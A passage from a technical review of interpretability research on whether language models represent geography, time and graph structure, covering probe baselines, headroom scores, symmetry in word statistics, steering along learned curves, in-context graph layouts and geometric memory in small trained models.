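Llama-2 clearly does better than this, but mostly because it identifies the right country or century. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's country would score 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude. Predicting year of death from the century alone would score 1.00 after rounding. Within a country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. Within a century, no method scored above 0.12.

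Averaging word vectors also can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. All the scores below are for the places and people that have such a vector. Pythia is another family of open language models.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
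|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors close most of the gap in R², and on year of death they are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B. They have advantages, since the right entity is already identified and the place names also came from Wikipedia. They compare less well on median error. Pythia and the article vectors have about the same R² on coordinates, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends heavily on the largest mistakes, such as putting a place on the wrong continent, and less on precision elsewhere.

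Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even on unseen names, does not distinguish a model of the world from fixed associations between words. This is not a claim that language models lack a model of the world. Barenholtz concedes that baselines of this kind cannot address causal evidence, such as experiments in which changing a hidden state changes the output, and that models larger than Llama-2-7B may do better. The criticism therefore does not apply to the neuron experiments, though these are too small to support strong conclusions.

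### Reading a score against a floor and a ceiling

Barenholtz compares probe scores with one particular baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general scale for reading them. The floor is the best R² that anyone could get from a stated set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best R² from everything the model receives. The distance between them is the headroom, and a probe's score becomes the share of the headroom it recovers:

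U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when the probe does no better than the simple inputs and 1 when the probe recovers everything that can be recovered.

For the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, Garg computed the floor from spelling alone, by counting every run of two to four characters in each name and training standard predictors on the counts. Spelling can reveal a lot. Some names in the US list include the state, for example, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". For places worldwide the floor was 0.61. Garg had no way to estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, so for the 7B model

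U = (0.88 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.7

The probe therefore recovers about 70% of what spelling leaves unexplained.

| Names | Floor from spelling | U, 7B model | U, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
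| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

New York City is the clear failure. The floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, so the 70B model's score of 0.36 is inside it and the 7B model's 0.22 is below it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and a probe could get this far by using those. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that the larger model's better score pointed towards detailed maps of individual cities in future models, but Garg notes that larger models may simply make better use of the same clues. The scores cannot tell these explanations apart. The near-chance result for missing boroughs fits this reading. (Garg also applied the method to probes of an Othello-playing model and of true and false statements, with mixed verdicts.)

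These values of U are approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes them too low, but the floors may make them too high, because a better predictor from spelling would raise the floor and lower every U. Spelling is also a weak baseline, because it includes nothing learned from other text. If we use Barenholtz's article vectors as the floor instead, U for Llama-2-7B is about a half on coordinates and only about a tenth on year of death. The model's hidden states therefore contain much more information about places than the spelling of their names does, but their advantage over fixed associations is smaller, especially for dates.

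### Why word associations contain a map

It may seem odd that word associations should contain coordinates at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation, which they prove for word vectors and then compare with language models. They start from a table M with a row and a column for every word. The entry for words i and j is approximately

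Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs at all. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would produce. Methods such as Word2Vec arrange the word vectors so that the dot product of any two approximates their entry in M.

Among the months, January and February occur together more often than January and July. The association between two months has what Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry if it depends only on the interval d between them, counted around the year so that December is next to January. They find that this symmetry holds well in Wikipedia. When it holds, the association can be written as C(d), and the dot products between the months' vectors must also depend only on d.

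Points evenly spaced around a circle have this property. If month i is at an angle of 30i degrees on a circle of radius 1, the dot product of months i and j is cos(30°(i − j)), which depends only on the interval. A single circle can match C only if C happens to be a cosine. But any symmetric C on twelve months is a sum of cosine waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more cycles a year, up to 6. Each wave adds coordinates in which the months go round that many times, and the weight of the wave with k cycles is

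λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(30°·k·d)

summed over the twelve intervals. If the association halved with each month of separation, for example, the weights for one, two and three cycles would be 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61. The wave with one cycle is the strongest, so the two directions in which the months differ most form a circle, in calendar order. The next wave bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp. (The wave with no cycles is the same for every month, so it disappears when the average vector is subtracted.)

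The same reasoning applies to years, except that they don't wrap around, so the circle becomes a rippled open curve. For US states, association depends on distance in two dimensions, and the result is a curved sheet. The symmetry is only approximate. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve for years has kinks at those years.

This also explains why linear probes work. A weighted sum of slow waves can approximate a quantity that changes in a straight line, such as latitude, and adding faster waves improves the fit. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the months and years formed much the same shapes as in the word vectors. The main patterns of variation across the 48 contiguous states also resembled the theory's predictions, after Karkada and colleagues set aside a pattern that tracked whether a state's name took two tokens.

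They then tested whether the circle depends on months being mentioned together. In effect, they removed every sentence that contained two months, by setting each month-to-month entry in the table to the value expected by chance. The word vectors fitted to this altered table still put the months in a circle and in the right order. (They left May out when finding the circle, because "may" is also a verb.)

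The circle survives the removal of the links between months because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so the months get their order from the words they occur with. A table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, while the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The weight of the seasonal waves grows with the number of seasonal words, whereas removing the links between months changes only 144 entries.

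### Are "map" and "word association" rivals?

If the theory is right, learning superficial statistics and learning a coherent representation are partly the same thing. A table of distances between cities is enough to reconstruct a map of them, up to rotation and reflection. Counts of which places are mentioned together work like a noisy version of that table, so a compact summary of the counts will be a rough map. Barenholtz's word vectors would then show that even very simple methods can learn a crude map, not that Llama-2 lacks one.

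Sorting places by country doesn't separate the two accounts either, because a blurred map would also get most of its R² from putting places in roughly the right country. It is more useful to test whether the model represents geography within countries, and one of Barenholtz's own results is quite good evidence that it does. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's hidden states that a linear map could predict from a place's country, a new probe ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe presumably made little use of this detail because nearly all of its score came from countries. When Barenholtz also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. For years of death within centuries, the same steps took the correlation from 0.13 to 0.03, so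 there is much less evidence of a fine-grained timeline of historical figures.

A harder test leaves out a whole continent. Every method, including Llama-2, then predicted the missing coordinates less accurately than guessing their average would have. This failure is compatible with a map of the kind that Karkada and colleagues describe, even though someone with a map of four continents and a sense of distance ought to be able to place the fifth. A linear probe fitted to one part of a curved surface will generally miss the rest.

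Calling the map a world model depends more on whether it affects what the model writes. The symmetry theory explains where the shapes come from, but neither it nor comparisons of probe scores show whether the map has this effect.

### Finding the curves and steering along them

An ordinary probe looks for a target chosen in advance, such as the year, and so finds at most one straight direction through a curved arrangement. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a probe that also learns the target. ("Superposition" here means that a hidden state is the sum of a vector for the date and vectors for everything else about the work.) For a work with release date z and hidden state x, the probe searches for a smooth function f and a linear readout that minimize the average of

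(f(z) − w·x − b)²

with f scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. It then looks for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it estimates the direction in the hidden state that goes with each function. Adding these directions together, each multiplied by its function, gives a curve φ(z) with a point for every date.

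Modell applied this to Llama-2-7B, using the release dates and US places from Gurnee and Tegmark's lists. The first function for dates was almost the date itself, so the ordinary probe had found the most readable function. For places, the first function was easier to read from the hidden states than either latitude or longitude. Modell then rotated the functions to make them easier to interpret. The rotated date functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the rotated place functions each picked out a single state.

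This bears on Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about membership features. If places lie on a sheet that bends through many dimensions, one linear readout can pick out a state and another can approximate latitude. A model could therefore have a map as well as directions that act like state labels, because both can be read from the same arrangement.

Modell then tested whether the model uses the curve. For 1,400 songs, films and books, Modell added 100 × φ(z) to the hidden state at the last token of the title, for every target year from 1950 to 2020 and at every layer in turn, and measured the probability that the model would give a release year within two years of the target. This probability rose above its normal level, with peaks at layers 8 and 14 depending on the work's actual release date. The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year, except when the target was in the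 1950s.

This is much broader causal evidence than the single time neuron, but the intervention succeeded only partially, and its success varied considerably with the target year. The added vector was also 100 times the size of the one that the probe had fitted, so the test shows that later layers respond to very large changes along these directions, but it gives less evidence of how much they rely on them in normal use. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, although probes could still read the dates from those layers. As with the swaps of facts in the previous section, the model may by then have copied the relevant information to later tokens.

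### Layouts described in the text

A model can learn roughly where Ohio is from associations across its training corpus, but not where a cup is in a scene that the prompt describes for the first time. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studies descriptions of such scenes, for example "The cup is above the table", with 61 objects and six relations. The model is a version of Llama-3.2 with three billion parameters.

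Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but the prompt contains the word "above", so a simple word count would do as well. In Garg's terms, the probes have almost no headroom over that baseline. The geometry is more informative, because if the model had a consistent three-dimensional space, "below" should point the opposite way to "above", and "above and to the right" should be the sum of its two parts.

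Tehenan and colleagues measured how close the vectors for paired spatial relations were to being opposite at layer 24, where a score of 1 means exactly opposite. In the full hidden state, "left" and "right" scored 0.96, "above" and "below" scored 0.45, and "in front" and "behind" scored 0.11. All three pairs scored above 0.97 after the researchers projected the vectors onto the few directions in which they varied most. For sums of relations in a plane, projection raised the average match from 0.40 to 0.99. Projecting onto so few dimensions removes most of the ways in which the vectors could differ, so the higher scores are weaker evidence than they look.

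Tehenan and colleagues also added the direction for a relation to the hidden state and asked the model where the object was. The answer gave the intended relation in 74.3% of 600 trials, including every trial for "above", "below" and "left", but only 62 of 100 for "in front" and 5 of 100 for "behind". A trial counted as a success if the answer contained the right word, so the added vector may have only made that word more likely, without moving the object in any internal space.

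*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B in English, Chinese and Arabic on problems whose answers are not stated in the prompt. In some, the model was given relations between several pairs of objects and had to work out the relation between two objects linked only indirectly. In others, it had to work out which way something faced after a series of turns, or where it ended up after a list of moves.

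Probes were much less successful here. In English, the best R² for the relative position of two objects was 0.38 in Llama and 0.37 in the instruction-tuned Qwen. For the final position after a list of moves, it was 0.39 in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen. For the direction something faced, it was about zero, and Qwen's answers to those questions were close to chance. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the spatial information peaked in the middle layers and then declined sharply towards the output. Llama answered no more than 4% of the questions correctly in any task, even though its probe scores were similar to Qwen's. That is far below chance for multiple-choice questions, so Llama may have had trouble with the answer format. An and colleagues report that intervening on these representations can change the models' answers, but conclude that the models use them only weakly in their final predictions.

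## Graphs described in the prompt

A prompt can state how two objects are related, as in "the cup is above the table," or imply a layout through the order of its words alone.

### Tracing a graph

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a task of this kind in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. Starting from one word, they moved repeatedly to a random neighbour (up, down, left or right) and wrote down each word they reached. This list, which could run to 1,400 words, was the whole prompt. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the last word is correct, so accuracy means the total probability the model gives to those neighbours.

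The words' meanings are unrelated to the grid, so any trace of it in the hidden states must come from the prompt. Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 positions and plotted the averages using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. With a long enough prompt, the 16 averages formed a recognizable grid. When the graph was a ring, the averages formed a ring, although that prompt listed random neighbouring pairs instead of a walk. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as expected of two fruits, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as they were in the graph.

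Graphs described in the prompt don't always override the meanings that a model learned in training. The days of the week, for example, already form a circle in the hidden states. When Park and colleagues placed the days in a different order around a new ring, the usual order still appeared in the two main directions of variation, and the new order appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model still followed the new ring well.

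### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the hidden states fit a graph, Park and colleagues used its Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all ordered pairs, so it counts each edge twice. The energy is low when the average hidden states of neighbours are close together.

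If a graph links three words in a row, apple – bird – car, and their vectors are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, each edge has a squared length of 1, so E = 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. If bird and car swap places, the three points are the same, but bird is no longer between its neighbours. The edge from apple to bird now has a squared length of 4, so E = 2 × (4 + 1) = 10.

The energy would be zero if all three words shared one point, although that arrangement would contain no information about the graph. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy by the same sum taken over every pair of words, neighbours or not, so shrinking all the vectors by the same factor doesn't change the score. In the example that sum is 12, and the two arrangements score 0.33 and 0.83.

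In Llama, the energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. On the 4-by-4 grid, accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. The amount of context needed before the climb began grew as a power law in the size of the grid.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model is in effect searching for a low-energy arrangement. Such a search would draw the graph. Suppose we give each word one number, keeping the sum of the squares fixed. The energy is lowest when every word gets the same number. Among the assignments uncorrelated with that one, the energy for the three-word graph is lowest when the numbers are in the ratio 1, 0, −1, which puts the words in the right order. For a grid or a ring, the two assignments with the next-lowest energy after the constant one work as coordinates on a page. Park and colleagues prove that if the hidden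 states minimize the energy while still spreading out in several directions, a PCA plot will show exactly these coordinates.

Park and colleagues also offer a tentative explanation for the sudden climb in accuracy. While the known edges form several disconnected pieces, the lowest-energy arrangements show only which piece a word belongs to, so the layout might appear when the pieces join up. They call this explanation a loose analogy, partly because their graphs are small. It also fits walks on a grid rather poorly, because the steps of a single walk are always connected. The pieces could be separate only if the model failed to register some of the steps.

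### Copying and mixing

The search is a hypothesis to explain the measured fall in energy. Arditi proposed a simpler one in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. Induction heads use this to find places where the current word occurred before, and raise the probability of whatever came next. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit will predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so this copying always gives a valid answer.

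The previous-token heads could also produce the grid, because they mix each word's vector with a neighbour's. Over many visits, a word's average vector becomes roughly its own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi applied this rule once to 16 random vectors, and a PCA plot of the results showed a clear grid.

The three-word graph shows why. If apple, bird and car start at vectors a, b and c, one round of mixing moves apple to a + b, car to c + b, and bird to b + (a + c)/2. Bird is then halfway between apple and car, wherever the three vectors started. If the starting vectors were all equally far apart, this one round lowers the normalized energy from 0.67 to 0.33 without any search.

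Arditi then switched off sets of 32 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40 but the grid remained, so the grid alone was not enough for good predictions. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, accuracy fell to about 0.30 and the grid broke up. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. This account doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since the previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt.

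It is harder to tell whether the grid is only a by-product. Park and colleagues shifted the last word's hidden state along the two main directions to another word's position. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of grid trials, compared with 17% without the shift. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), Ransome removed a three-dimensional subspace containing the grid, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

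Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying heads work. That seems more likely than the geometry being a pure by-product, but it doesn't follow that the model uses the grid as a map. If Arditi is right about mixing, the directions that contain the grid also contain information about the preceding word. Induction heads need that information, so removing those directions could damage copying directly.

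*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence that models do more than copy. Each square of a hidden 4-by-4 grid had four words, and each visit to a square produced one of them at random. After a long walk, the model gave higher scores to words from neighbouring squares, even for pairs of words that had never appeared in succession. Copying exact pairs can't produce this result, but a looser kind of copying perhaps could, because words from the same square appear near similar words.

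Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed stretches of a walk on a grid and a walk on a ring, both using the same 16 words. When a prompt contained equal amounts of each, both layouts appeared in the hidden states, in separate directions. They then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Inserting a late-layer state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt moved the predictions towards grid neighbours, including pairs that never appeared in the ring prompt.

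Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying and inferred structure both contribute. The patching result only weakly supports this, because the inserted state came from a prompt in which those pairs could have occurred, so copying might already have produced the prediction there. Their normalized energy also rose slightly as the prompt grew, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a better fit should lower it.

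### Keeping pairs together

Prompts more often state relations in sentences, such as "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." To answer a question about Bob, the model has to track which country goes with each person, a process researchers call binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models link entities to their attributes with something like matching tags. When a prompt says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the hidden state for "Alice" is approximately a vector for Alice plus a tag vector, and the hidden state for "France" is approximately a vector for France plus a partner tag. Bob and Thailand have a different pair of tags. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the two people's tags, the model answered as if Alice lived in Thailand. Swapping the countries' tags as well restored the original pairing.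 Because the tags are largely separate from the content, a probe can use them to recover whole propositions from a prompt.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models can retrieve one member of a pair by the pair's position in the list, but in longer lists this becomes unreliable for pairs in the middle. The models then also use the content of the other member and a more direct pointer to the answer.

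Tags show which items belong together but not how those items fit into a wider structure. If Paul is John's parent and John is Eric's, the model must combine two bindings to conclude that Paul is Eric's ancestor.

### Family trees

A suitable geometry would make such conclusions automatic. Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, trained small networks to judge who descends from whom in the Kennedy, Nehru-Gandhi and Rothschild families. The networks often placed people in two dimensions so that each person's descendants were inside a cone extending from that person's point. In suitable coordinates, an ancestor has a larger value than a descendant on both axes.

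For example, Paul could be at (3, 3), his children John and Mary at (2, 1) and (1, 2), and John's son Eric at (1, 0). Paul is higher than Eric on both axes, so Paul is Eric's ancestor, and that fact doesn't need to be stored separately. John and Mary are each higher than the other on only one axis, so neither descends from the other. For the Kennedys, 123 of 200 networks learned their training data perfectly, and the cone rule worked with at least 99% accuracy in 57 of those, so this arrangement is common but not the only one that works.

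Baek and colleagues looked for similar structure in language models given a list of parents and children in the prompt. In a later version of the study, *Investigating Representation Universality*, they trained a probe to find a subspace of the hidden states in which descendants fit inside cones. They then patched activations in this subspace and report that this affected the answers to questions about the family in five models. The patching result is stronger evidence than a plot, but they caution that nobody knows how a language model truly represents a graph, which makes any proposed geometry hard to confirm.

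### When the layout goes unused

Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if it can be decoded but does not affect the response. They studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

They presented each graph in two formats. In one, the walk was the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model continued. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first format but struggled in the second, even with walks of 1,500 words. Yet the hidden states fitted the graph about equally well in both formats, if anything slightly better in the second.

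Copying may explain the difference. When the model continues the walk directly, the last token is the current word, which is the cue an induction head needs. In the other format, several formatting tokens come between the walk and the answer. If the models could use the grid itself, these tokens should matter much less.

The next task required the models to use the layout. After the walk, they saw pairs of words linked by a rule, such as "two squares down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. The example pairs showed which direction counted as down, which the walk alone doesn't reveal. On the 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules, and the models performed poorly in most other settings.

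Even 40% is not far above what a model could score by using simple shortcuts. For the one-step rule, naming any word that had been next to the new word in the walk would score 33%. For the two-step rule, the six examples in the prompt use up 12 of the 16 words, leaving only three besides the new word, so guessing among those would also score 33%.

To test whether the rule itself was the main obstacle, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of every word's coordinates and kept the examples. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so the main obstacle lay elsewhere. They also put several completed versions of the task at the start of the prompt, which should have made clear that the walk and the examples were connected, but this did not help. The words' hidden states fitted the grid less well in the examples than during the walk, so some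 of the layout was lost at the point where the model had to use it.

The same study, from February 2026, tested four closed models that write out their reasoning before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models scored close to perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, and they often recognized from a walk that the words formed a grid. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their scores but didn't make them perfect. All four models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have followed, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The hidden states of closed models are also unavailable, so researchers can't check whether the models had a map they failed to use.

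Models sometimes use the structure they form from a prompt. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* describes a subspace in the middle layers that becomes more consistent across prompts as the number of examples grows. Removing it made the models' inferences significantly worse, and when the researchers corrupted the input, restoring the subspace recovered performance. In Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, by contrast, the hidden states contained a good map of the grid, but the models mostly failed at questions that could be answered from it.

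## Small models trained on the edges of a known graph

The models in the previous section had to infer the grid from each prompt. A model can also learn a graph during training, as it learns which city is the capital of which country, and store it in its weights. To study how the weights represent a graph, researchers train small models on little except the graph's edges, with a meaningless token for each node. The researchers know every link the model has seen, and the tokens have no prior word associations that could reflect the graph's layout. Any structure in the vectors beyond the individual links must therefore come from how the model stores those links.

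### Two ways to store an edge

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast two forms of storage. Each has a formula for f(u)[v], the score a model gives to node v as the next token after node u. In associative memory,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v)

where Φ(u) is the embedding of u. The embeddings are arbitrary, for example random vectors with so many dimensions that any two are almost at right angles. The matrix W contains all the knowledge. It is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over every edge, and because the embeddings are nearly at right angles, multiplying Φ(u) into it cancels every term except those for u's own edges. Only u's neighbours get a high score. W is in effect a lookup table, a disguised version of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of 1s and 0s that marks its edges.

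Geometric memory, in its simplest form, does without W:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)·Φ(v)

When the embeddings themselves have to encode the edges, linked nodes need embeddings that point in similar directions. If A and C are both close to B, they will tend to be fairly close to each other, even though they never appeared together in training.

A path of four nodes, A – B – C – D, makes the difference concrete. The lookup table scores A against B, C and D as 1, 0 and 0. For the geometric version, we can split the adjacency matrix into its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, and its eigenvalue is its weight in the matrix. The eigenvalues here are 1.618, 0.618, −0.618 and −1.618. If we keep the two largest and multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, we get two coordinates for each node:

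- A = (0.47, 0.47)
- B = (0.77, 0.29)
- C = (0.77, −0.29)
- D = (0.47, −0.47)

The nodes lie along an arc in path order. A's scores against B, C and D are now about 0.50, 0.22 and 0.00, so they fall with distance along the path, although the only input was three edges.

The scores reflect distance because we left out some of the eigenvectors. With all four, the scores would go back to 1, 0 and 0. The largest eigenvalues matter most for distance. As with chained relations, multiplying the adjacency matrix by itself follows longer routes through the graph, which leaves the eigenvectors unchanged but raises the eigenvalues to higher powers. At the fourth power, 1.618 becomes 6.9 and 0.618 becomes 0.15.

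Leaving out half the matrix also introduces errors, so geometric memory is approximate, unlike a lookup table. A now has a positive score with C, although the two are not linked, and B scores higher with itself (0.67) than with either neighbour (0.50).

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star graph in 2024 to be hard for models that learn by predicting the next token. Many arms of equal length branch out from a central node and never meet. The model is given the node at the end of one arm and has to list that arm's nodes from the centre outwards. After the first step this is easy, because each node has only one possible successor. But to take the first step, the model has to choose the right arm using only the node at its far end.

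In the original task, each prompt listed all the edges of a new graph. Models learned to continue along an arm but picked the arm at random. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced this failure even with only two arms. They then trained models on a single fixed graph, with no edges in the prompt. Some training examples gave a node and one of its neighbours, together covering every edge. Others gave complete paths for 75% of the arms. The training data included the remaining arms only as separate edges, and because the arms share no nodes except the centre, the model could not reuse parts of the complete paths.

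If the model stored the edges in a lookup table, it would have to trace the path from the last node back to the centre, one lookup at a time, before producing its first token. This should be very hard to learn. Training rewards only the final answer, so a model that gets part of the chain right does no better than one that gets none of it right, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. Noroozizadeh and colleagues present this argument as an intuition because existing proofs of hardness do not cover this exact task.

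A 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model, which processes sequences without attention, still learned to choose the first node on unseen arms, with up to 100% accuracy in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Guessing among 10,000 arms would succeed 0.01% of the time. Earlier successes at this kind of implicit reasoning involved at most about 200 entities, or only two steps.

The model learned the nodes in each path in no particular order. If the later nodes had helped by teaching it to work backwards from the end of the arm, it should have learned the nodes nearest the end first. It also succeeded when the path examples contained only the first node.

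The embeddings suggest how the model finds an arm's first node from its end node. The embeddings of these two nodes pointed in more similar directions than those of nodes from different arms, even on arms whose complete paths the model had never seen. The model could therefore pick the neighbour of the centre whose embedding was closest to the end node's, which takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups.

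Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the transformer's embeddings at their random starting values so that they could not form a map. The model then failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence that lookup tables are bad at such chains. But embeddings make up a large share of the weights when there are tens of thousands of nodes, so freezing them also leaves the model with much less to train, which could also explain the failure. A more direct test would be to move one end node's embedding into another arm's cluster and see whether the prediction changes to that arm's first node.

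On the large graphs, models also needed to see edges in both directions. Models that saw only edges pointing away from the centre struggled to produce paths in either direction. Models that saw only edges pointing towards the centre could often list an arm from its end back to the centre, one lookup at a time, but failed when they had to start from the centre. Yet a tiny transformer formed a map from edges in only one direction. The reversed edges may therefore matter more for retrieving the answer than for forming the map, but the experiments don't settle this.

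In a harder version, each node outside the centre has two successors until the path ends, so the model has to choose at every step. The transformer still beat chance, but the task was much harder for it when the path examples left out everything beyond certain first steps than when they left out only some end nodes.

### Explanations that don't work

A lookup table and a map can both fit the edges perfectly, so something in training must favour the map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the obvious explanations, mostly on tiny graphs: a path-star with four arms, a 4-by-4 grid, a ring of 15 nodes and an irregular graph in two pieces. Their simplest network had an embedding layer, one trainable matrix, and an output layer that reused the embeddings. Freezing the embeddings forces this network to store the graph in the matrix, as a lookup table.

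The clusters also appeared in models trained only on edges, more clearly in Mamba than in the transformer. This suggests that models can form the map without practising on paths, even though a map makes path questions easier. Models trained on the tiny graphs all formed maps without any path examples. A large model trained on edges alone and then on paths briefly reached high accuracy on unseen arms before its performance collapsed. This is less convincing than stable success, but the brief accuracy would be surprising if training on edges had left no map.

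Limited capacity doesn't explain the map either. The tiny networks learned every edge even with frozen embeddings, so they had enough capacity for a lookup table. With trainable embeddings, they formed a map even when each embedding had 512 dimensions and the graph had only 15 nodes. The map also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two standard techniques for discouraging memorization.

Training seems to find the lookup table more easily than the map. In a wide network with frozen embeddings, the lookup table formed in two training steps. The map took about 100 steps on the tiny path-star, and about 200 in a wider set of runs. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, at which no map formed. A narrow network with a learning rate of 0.01 also needed about 500 steps to store the path-star or the grid as a lookup table. Even so, none of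 these results suggests that models end up with the map because it is easier to find. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare the map's emergence to grokking, in which a model memorizes its training data early and generalizes much later.

The last candidate is compression. In many learning problems, a general rule takes far less space than a list of examples, and training may drift towards the shorter description. But the edges of these graphs follow no rule that would let some be predicted from the others. For a graph with E edges and V nodes, a lookup table takes about E log₂V bits, because it stores one node for each edge. A map that gives each node m coordinates, each with Δ possible values, takes Vm log₂Δ bits.

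For the ring of 15 nodes, the lookup table needs 15 × 3.9 ≈ 59 bits. A map with two coordinates and about 7.5 values for each needs 2 × 15 × 2.9 ≈ 87 bits, so it is longer. If the table has to list each edge in both directions, it needs 117 bits, and the map is shorter. That small advantage can't fully explain why maps form, because they also formed in small graphs when the model saw each edge in only one direction. A similar calculation based on the size of the weights also gives a near tie.

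This argument covers only sparse graphs, which have about as many edges as nodes. The Freebase knowledge graph was denser, with about 16 facts per entity. Compression might favour geometry more strongly in such graphs, depending on how many coordinates a good map would need. Formal bounds on capacity address that question separately.

### The spectral account

Although it is unclear why the map beats the lookup table, there is a partial explanation of which map appears. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the middle matrix from their network, leaving a version of Node2Vec, an older method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. Its scores are simply dot products of embeddings. Such a model can imitate a lookup table for any graph only in a contrived way, for example by giving every edge its own coordinate. Successive nodes on a path would then be (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0,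 0, 1, 1), and each would be similar to its immediate neighbours but at right angles to everything else. (A three-dimensional plot could make even these vectors look like a global map, so the researchers also compared the embeddings of every pair of nodes.)

The Node2Vec embeddings formed neater rings and grids than the transformer's. They used the patterns that change most slowly from each node to its neighbours, which are essentially the layouts with low Dirichlet energy from the previous section. Training favoured these few eigenvectors, a tendency known as spectral bias. Most earlier theories explained it by assuming an outside pressure such as too few dimensions, a penalty on the weights, or stopping training early. But these embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, and training used no weight penalty.

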